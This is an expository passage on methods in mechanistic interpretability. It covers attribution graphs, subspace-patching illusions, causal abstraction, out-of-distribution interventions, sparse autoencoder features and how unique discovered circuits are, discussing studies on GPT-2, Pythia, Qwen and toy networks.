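Nodes and edges express some of the most fine-grained claims in the field. A node means that a particular feature matters on this prompt, and an edge gives how much of one feature's input came directly from another. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so if two edges contribute 6 and −2, the feature receives 4.

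Claims based on the graph also directly describe the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the graph explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. Matching outputs don't establish this, because the error terms guarantee the match. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts.

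Ameisen and colleagues intervened in the original model. They grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes", set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value, and checked whether the other groups and the output changed as the graph predicted. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph shows one pathway that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit it would get by adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the pathways are largely separate, but not an exact account of the arithmetic.

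Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually steered several features at once and checked only the direction of the effects. They also tried a range of layers and used the one where the effect was largest. They say the graphs make much finer predictions than these interventions can test.

Some of the agreement is also close to automatic. Suppose the graph claims that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. With attention held fixed, suppressing A is almost bound to reduce B, because the experiment runs on the same weights the researchers used to calculate the edge from A to B. Only the later effects, on C and on the word, can count as evidence against the graph. The interventions may also push activations outside their natural range, because setting features to zero often changed the output too little and the researchers used negative values instead.

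They also ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs are informative overall, but many individual edges could still be wrong. When they disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later and diverged further after that. *DifFRACT* (2026) runs a similar test on an image generator. It ablates one source feature at a time in the original model and measures the change in each target feature. The graphs it tests come from its own case studies, so they are not an independent sample.

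The labels can be misleading too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. So a feature labelled "say 'during'" on one prompt probably stands for something narrower.

Holding attention fixed leaves out part of the mechanism. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not what made the model attend to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

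### What a successful steering result supports

| Axis | Strongest statement |
|---|---|
| Unit | Adding this vector at this layer changes the behaviour, though other vectors may do the same (for attribution graphs, the unit is usually a group of features) |
| Role | The later layers respond to the vector by producing more, or less, of the behaviour |
| Range of inputs | This holds on average for the kind of prompts tested, and individual prompts may respond differently |
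| Size of effect | At this strength, the behaviour changes by this much, with this much loss of coherence |

To claim that v is better than other vectors, a researcher has to compare it with random vectors of the same length and with vectors for other concepts, and report how the model behaves without steering. To claim that the model itself uses v, the researcher also has to show that activations vary along v on ordinary prompts and that removing this variation changes the behaviour.

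## Does intervening on a direction or a feature give a finer answer?

A claim about a direction is finer than a claim about an attention head, but there are far more alternatives to rule out. A researcher can test all 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small, but the same layer has infinitely many directions. A researcher who searches for a direction that produces a certain result may find one even if the network doesn't use it.

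### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching along a direction copies only part of a component's activity. If v is a vector of length 1, the position of the activity h along v is the number v·h. The patch replaces this number with its value from another run, h′, and leaves the rest of h alone:

h ← h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and returns x:

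h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output doesn't depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input, but the output would change if something else changed h₂. All the information travels through h₃.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activity from a run on x′ = −1:

| What the researcher copies | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
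|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₁ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The position along (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The position along (1, 1, 0) depends on the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in one run and −1 in the other. The patch lowers this sum by 2 by lowering each value by 1. This moves h₂ to −1, and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The patch uses the difference between the inputs in h₁, which does not affect the output, to change h₂, which is the same for every input without the patch. Someone who saw only the outputs would wrongly conclude that the network carries x along this line.

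Copying h₁ and h₂ together doesn't change the output, but copying only their component along one line in that plane flips it. The narrower intervention has created an effect that is absent when the whole plane is copied.

Ablation doesn't expose the problem either. If the researcher sets the position along the line to zero, the hidden values become (x/2, −x/2, x) and the output falls from x to 0. Activity varies along this line on ordinary inputs, and removing that variation changes the behaviour, even though the unmodified network computes its output through h₃.

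### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The team searched for directions that control this signal, using an algorithm that adjusted each direction until patching along it changed the answer as if the names had traded places. They looked for one direction inside the layer 8 MLP, which had no significant role in Wang and colleagues' account of the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

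| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The line in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That line without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The line in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That line without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average. The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that cannot reach the residual stream. Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so for the residual stream direction the team removed the part that does not affect where the name movers attend. After these removals, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of it.

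MLPs are prone to this problem because they have more neurons than outputs. This one has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. They can still vary with the input, as h₁ does. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore expect to find such a direction in almost any MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream.

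The results were similar for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a line could make the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the ignored part. This also suggests why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not located them. In layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on one line, and that intervention also depends on the ignored part. The edit can create a new path to the answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

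Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because an earlier component can't bypass it at a given token. They also recommend gathering evidence beyond the final output. For their own residual direction, they checked that the S-inhibition heads write to it and that the name mover heads are sensitive to it.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output is a bad test, because even h₃ fails it. The direction of h₃, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. Patching with the first part alone moves the output only a fifth as far as patching h₃ does. With x = 1 and x′ = −1, the output is 0.6 instead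 of −1.

That fifth comes from leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, takes the output all the way to −1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make h₃ look worse, but it makes h₃ look better. The toy network is still too small to show whether the test works. Its single output depends on only one direction, so removing the ignored part of (1, 1, 0) and rescaling gives exactly the same vector.

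Their argument about coordinates is harder to answer. Define a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₂ − h₁. On any input a = x and b = −x, and since 2h₂ = a + b,

output = a + b + h₃ = x − x + x

The network is the same in both descriptions, but under this one it copies x, cancels the copy, and copies x again. Patching along (1, 1, 0) replaces a, which carries x.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is arbitrary in the toy network. They reply that in GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the activity of components that seem to have different functions, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also think strong signals are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another, especially since random weights give the same result.

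Wu and colleagues also say that a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right is not a meaningful finding. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half while the right name's probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the logit difference on this task is usually about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Cutting the difference by 46.7% would leave the right name about 6 times as probable, which is a large effect for one component. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair.

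Both sides accept that patching the direction in the MLP shifts the answer and that patching the whole MLP doesn't. They disagree about whether to say that the MLP plays no part or that two parts of it cancel out. The choice depends on which units an explanation is allowed to use, and further patching can't settle it by itself because both descriptions fit the same activity. But no input puts the toy network in the state (0, −1, 1), and that is true whichever coordinates are used to describe the state.

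### Causal abstraction and alignment search

Distributed alignment search, the method that found these directions, is part of a framework called causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues developed the framework to make precise the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm. For the claim to hold, the algorithm has to match the network's answers both on ordinary inputs and after interventions. If changing a step in the algorithm changes its answer, then changing the corresponding part of the network should change the network's answer in the same way.

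Take a network that sees two pairs of shapes and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm computes L (does the left pair match?) and R (does the right pair match?), then answers "yes" if L = R. To test whether some part of the network holds L, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, that might hold L.
2. Choose a rotation W, and use it to rewrite the layer's activity h in new coordinates, z = Wh. The first k coordinates are the proposed home of L.
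3. Run the network on a base input, such as circle–circle and square–triangle, and on a source input, such as circle–square and star–star.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap. L was "yes" and becomes "no", R stays "no", and so the answer changes from "no" to "yes".
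6. Adjust W, without touching the network's weights, to make the network more likely to give the algorithm's answer. Repeat over many pairs of inputs.
7. On new pairs, count how often the two answers agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

With k = 1, the method searches for a single direction and patches along it. It can find information spread over many neurons that patching single neurons would miss. Wu and colleagues used it on the name-position signal in GPT-2 Small. No direction within a single layer 8 head could control the signal (0% accuracy), while a direction in the attention layer's combined output reached about 48%. The signal is spread over several heads, so testing only single heads would have given the wrong answer.

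### With unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm fits

A rotation can only find information that lies along straight lines or in flat subspaces. Networks may store some information in other ways, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any reversible map. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, given these assumptions:

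- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps of values that come from actual inputs, the kind alignment search uses. Its assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

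Roughly, the result holds because the activity identifies the input if no layer loses information. An unrestricted map can therefore compute the algorithm's steps for that input and put each result in its own coordinates. After a swap, it can produce whatever activity makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The match then comes entirely from the map, so it provides no information about how the network computes.

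Sutter and colleagues used a small reversible neural network as the map. For a version of the matching-pairs task, rotations fitted the algorithm well in the early layers of a three-layer network but much worse in the third. Earlier researchers had read this difference as evidence about where the network holds the intermediate results. With the more flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on networks with random weights.

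They also tried Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm first decides which of two orders the names follow, then picks the name. The flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. It also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network can do the task.

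The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find one that works on new data. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. Another algorithm for the matching-pairs task, which copies the first item before comparing anything, stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small to fit it.

A high score is therefore informative only if we know what kind of map produced it. With a rotation, the score for the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own progress at the task, as one would hope if the mechanism were in the model and not created by the map. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may supply part of the solution. Running the same search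 on an untrained copy of the network, and testing the resulting map on new names, would show how much of a score the map can produce without a learned mechanism.

### Activity outside the natural range

Interventions often produce activity that no ordinary input would, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. The patched state (0, −1, 1) is an extreme example. For a simpler one, suppose the natural activity for some class of inputs fills a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Patching single coordinates can produce points outside the natural range for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

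Grant and colleagues measured how far three methods move activity from its natural distribution: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of alignment search. All three moved activity further from that distribution than natural samples differ from one another.

Some of these shifts are harmless. If later layers ignore a change, it can't affect a claim about what those layers compute. Others switch on a part of the network that is normally silent. In one of the paper's examples, a layer has three units, and the network assigns an input to class A if their total is above zero. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B, much as one would build and apply a steering vector:

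| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, after the addition | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, after the addition | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B inputs now count as A, which makes the intervention look completely successful, but the first does so because of activity in unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Moving that input's altered activity to the nearest mixture of the two A inputs' activities makes unit 3 inactive again and returns the total to zero.

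Researchers who test only some contexts can also miss a side effect that appears in others. In an extended version of the example, the altered input still counts as A in some contexts, but in others a signal too weak to matter by itself makes it count as a third class, C.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm is "inherently claim dependent". The patch along (1, 1, 0) is good evidence that one can control the toy network's output through that line, but misleading evidence that the network normally sends x along it. Even a change that leaves a whole layer's output the same can undermine a claim about individual weights, because their separate contributions may change and cancel out. So no list of safe interventions could cover every claim.

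The paper's partial remedy is to add a penalty to alignment search that pulls the patched activity towards the average of natural activity that should have the same values for the algorithm's steps. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version of the penalty cut the shift along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found transferred better to new classes. But a smaller shift can still activate a silent pathway, and the paper gives no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

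### Are autoencoder features the basic units?

Researchers can limit the search by fixing the list of directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder provides such a list, since it learns its dictionary without reference to the behaviour they later want to explain. If its features were the network's own basic units, an intervention on one would have a clear meaning.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a canonical list of units would have to be unique and complete, with no unit divisible into smaller ones. They compared dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same activity. GPT-2 Small had eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, and Gemma 2 2B had two, with 16,384 and 32,768.

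To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a feature improves the reconstruction of the network's activity, the smaller dictionary lacked some of its information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how closely their directions matched, with a cosine cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one, according to the summary in Lin and Liu (2026), *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, though the exact share probably depends on the cut-off. Even so, failing to find a feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the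 network lacks the concept.

The features of a larger dictionary aren't necessarily closer to indivisible units. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", and training favours this because it rewards using few features at a time. These nine features are more specific, but each can still be divided into a colour and a shape.

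Leask and colleagues looked for features made up of simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If ablating the Einstein feature changes an answer, the ablation alone can't show whether the model needed the whole combination or only the part about Germany. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether basic units exist at all.

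A feature can also be inactive when the information it represents is present. For example, a feature for "dog" may come to carry "animal" as well, so that the "animal" feature doesn't activate on text about dogs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore warns against taking an inactive feature to mean that the information is absent. Even when true features exist, whether an autoencoder finds them can depend on a training setting. In a synthetic experiment the survey describes, with 128 known features, the autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the known features when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

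The survey, which covers work up to October 2026, grades the evidence separately for each kind of claim. These are three of its categories:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature has this meaning | Selected examples that activate it | The description predicts activity on new examples | It also handles near misses and does not fit similar features |
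| The feature plays this part in the mechanism | It is active together with others, or behaviour changes in a test without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Tests also rule out other pathways and reconstruction error |
| The feature is useful for control | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with some check on other abilities | Matched comparisons with other methods, including side effects |

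Reconstruction error matters because an autoencoder never reproduces the activity exactly. If a researcher changes a feature and then substitutes the autoencoder's output for the original activity, the result mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the error. The researcher can avoid this by adding only the intended change:

h ← h + (new value − old value) × direction of the feature

This leaves h exactly as it was if the feature is not changed, but changing the feature may still push the activity outside the natural range.

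Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish which mechanism the unmodified model uses, and they cite the subspace illusion as the clearest example. They add that a feature can be useful for controlling the model even if the account of its role is wrong.

Greater detail doesn't guarantee better control either. In one benchmark that the survey discusses, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. Steering with a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while steering with its counterpart built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. When researchers already know what they want to control, the survey recommends trying a plain direction before training an autoencoder. According to the survey, the case for autoencoders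 is stronger in exploratory work, where nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

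## If a circuit passes its test, would other circuits pass too?

In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argued that researchers can understand most neurons in modern language models directly, without an autoencoder. One of its examples was a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in the model Qwen3-32B. The model normally answers a riddle about the film with "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

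The random neurons are a good control that shows the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied these questions in smaller models with newly chosen groups. Qwen3-32B did not fit in the available memory, so nobody has retested Goodfire's 18 neurons in this way.

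### Every subset of twelve neurons

A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one, called the margin. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mainly by how much zeroing them lowered the margin.

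Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of single neurons added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the group chosen on these questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly moved, even when the other question had a different right letter. The activations were nearly constant, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing removed a constant that the later layers depend on, and there is no evidence that the neurons carry information about Paris or about which letter is right.

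The second study used two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz took a simpler question, which asks who the main character is, and copied the activations of 12 neurons at the last token into the two-step question. The table shows how often this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, which is "Simba" in this example.

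| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Model now prefers the intermediate answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated text starts with it | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Smallest subset that works for *The Lion King* | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each work | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Random neurons never changed the preference. However, "Simba" is also the answer to the question that the activations came from, so the patch may have just carried over that answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the model uses "Simba" as an intermediate step to reach "Scar". Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin in the median case, so part of the effect is general disruption.

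It is tempting to read disjoint subsets (those with no neuron in common) as backup copies of a mechanism, but they can also result from simple addition. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4.5, any five of them change the answer, and so do five of the remaining seven. If the margin is 7.5, a change takes eight neurons, and the four left over are too few. The measured effects were roughly additive, and disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. (Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.)

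Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets using the margin and did not check what text they produce. The search also covered only 12 preselected neurons, so where it found no disjoint subsets, the model's other neurons might still contain an alternative.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can count the alternatives in a whole network only if the network is tiny. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways.

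In one search, which started from circuits, researchers ran every possible subset of the network's neurons and connections by itself and found 85 that always gave the right output. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted the labellings that fit the neurons' activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

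The other search started from algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate steps, using the swaps from causal abstraction as the test. The team tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements of these steps that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. In a second network of the same size, they found 59 circuits with 114,230 labellings, and 4 of the 56 XOR formulas they tried had a perfect placement.

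Some of these are not serious rivals. For one circuit in the second network, the paper lists all 24 labellings. Two of them differ only in the last neuron, which computes "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are the neurons that feed it. These gates differ only when P and Q are both 0, and no input produces that state in this network. Similarly, two of the four formulas use the same two neurons, but each neuron stands for a condition (such as "both inputs are 1") in one formula and for its negation in the other.

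Other differences are real, since each of the four formulas fits more than one set of neurons. The number of explanations also grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labellings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelling.

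It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, so models that perform many tasks may have fewer valid explanations. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues also leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so.

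### Different connections, similar behaviour

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and see whether it finds the same circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as by predicting D after A B C D … A B C.

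They drew each sample of words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixture of all four, which made five conditions. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the connections and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. With three samples per condition in each of five models, they had 75 circuits.

The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap is small but statistically reliable, so someone who compared only the graphs might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

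To test this, the team took the connections found in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the condition where they were found

A value of 1 means the added connections help as much in the other conditions as in the original one. The value was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.97 in the largest, where the gains were 73.3 points in the other conditions and 75.6 in the original one. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave values between 0.94 and 0.99.

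The results depend heavily on which connections count as shared. In the largest model, the universal core kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the universal core had lost.

Some of the whole circuits are still not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words keep more connections. The difference reversed in four of the five models on subject–verb agreement, which suggests that it is not a general effect of word frequency.

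They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in vector at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of the reported swaps were in late layers. In the model with 410 million parameters, the swap was at layer 23 of 24. By then the vector must contain most of the answer, so the swap would work however the model had computed it.

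### Keeping a component or keeping its connections

A circuit's score depends heavily on which connections the researcher keeps when testing it. Suppose a head sends its output to 40 later components, and ACDC has selected one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps that connection and sends the head's activity from a corrupted prompt along the other 39. A node-level test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level, keeps all 40, including the 39 that ACDC rejected, because the head is part of the circuit.

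In the largest model, the universal core scored about 12% in the edge-level test and about 97% in the node-level test, a difference of 85 points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The core has few connections, but they involve many components, so keeping everything those components send restores much of the network. The full circuits had less room to improve, because they already scored well at the edge level.

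A high node-level score can support a claim about a set of components, but not about the particular connections between them. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their 26 heads is a node-level score. Miller and colleagues got a higher score for the same circuit when they ablated connections instead of heads, so edge-level scores aren't always lower.

### Could the tests have found separate mechanisms?

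Failing to find specialised circuits in Pythia means little if the method could not have detected them. To check whether it could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers with two known mechanisms, using the first token of the prompt as a cue for which one to use. With one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and with the other, it must ignore the prompt's sequence and answer from a table it memorised in training.

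Seven of the ten learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. The team then ran their usual procedure on these six:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of combined connections in common | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Result of the transfer test | Accuracy carried over almost perfectly (ratio 0.999) | Rule-specific connections gave no benefit (transfer efficiency −0.056) |

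The method can thus detect a difference as sharp as that between copying and memory, but slighter differences are harder to detect. In the Pythia experiments on copying, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the band on which a circuit was found. It could easily miss a smaller advantage.

The team did find such an advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, in every model. They regard it as an artefact of resampling because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But zeros left the three largest models almost unable to do the task, and the condition-specific connections then raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which left little room for an advantage to appear. When the team used averages instead, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in two models it was about 7 points, larger than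 with resampling. A small amount of specialisation is therefore still possible. The experiments also couldn't rule out specialisation by token position, because ACDC keeps or deletes a connection at all positions together.

### When analysts make different choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that circuit searches return interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using circuits to do this would write compatible accounts.

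Mahale tested GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John, varying seven choices, including the search objective, the replacement values, the metric and the threshold. Every option came from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which part of the network it mostly occupied and how spread out it was.

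Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers (41.1%), and the next most common was that it is in the late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but the statements still differed 59.4% of the time.

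Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. About 18% of all pairs consist of one circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000. The two circuits in such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers they occupied, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information about location.

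Mahale's reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues concerns which prompts the circuits get right. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. But circuits that succeed on unrelated prompts also agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance would give about 59.7% agreement here, so kappa is (0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597), or about 0.015. Knowing which prompts one circuit gets right hardly helps predict which ones another gets right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

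These results conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale kept the task fixed and changed the method. Many of Mahale's circuits also barely do the task. A third of them have only 10 connections, and accuracy at the low end was 51%, about chance for a choice between two names. Circuits that perform near chance will show little agreement, whatever the mechanism in the model. They may have met the threshold because more than half of the surviving combinations used a metric called comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much damage removing it does. In the four larger Pythia models, by contrast, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the copying task.

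Mahale's objection is stronger for circuits that work well. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so the few mistakes that good circuits made were largely unrelated from one circuit to another. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, but those figures include chance agreement. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples.

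The Pythia circuits may therefore match in average accuracy but differ on individual prompts. If so, the difference doesn't seem to come from word frequency, because circuits from different frequency bands agreed slightly more often than circuits from the same band. Mahale's results cover one model and one task, and a planned replication on a Pythia model would allow a closer comparison.

### Claims that hold for every passing circuit

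When several explanations pass the same test, a claim still holds if it is true of all of them. Another circuit's success doesn't contradict the claim "This circuit is enough for the task under this test," but it does contradict "This is the circuit for the task."

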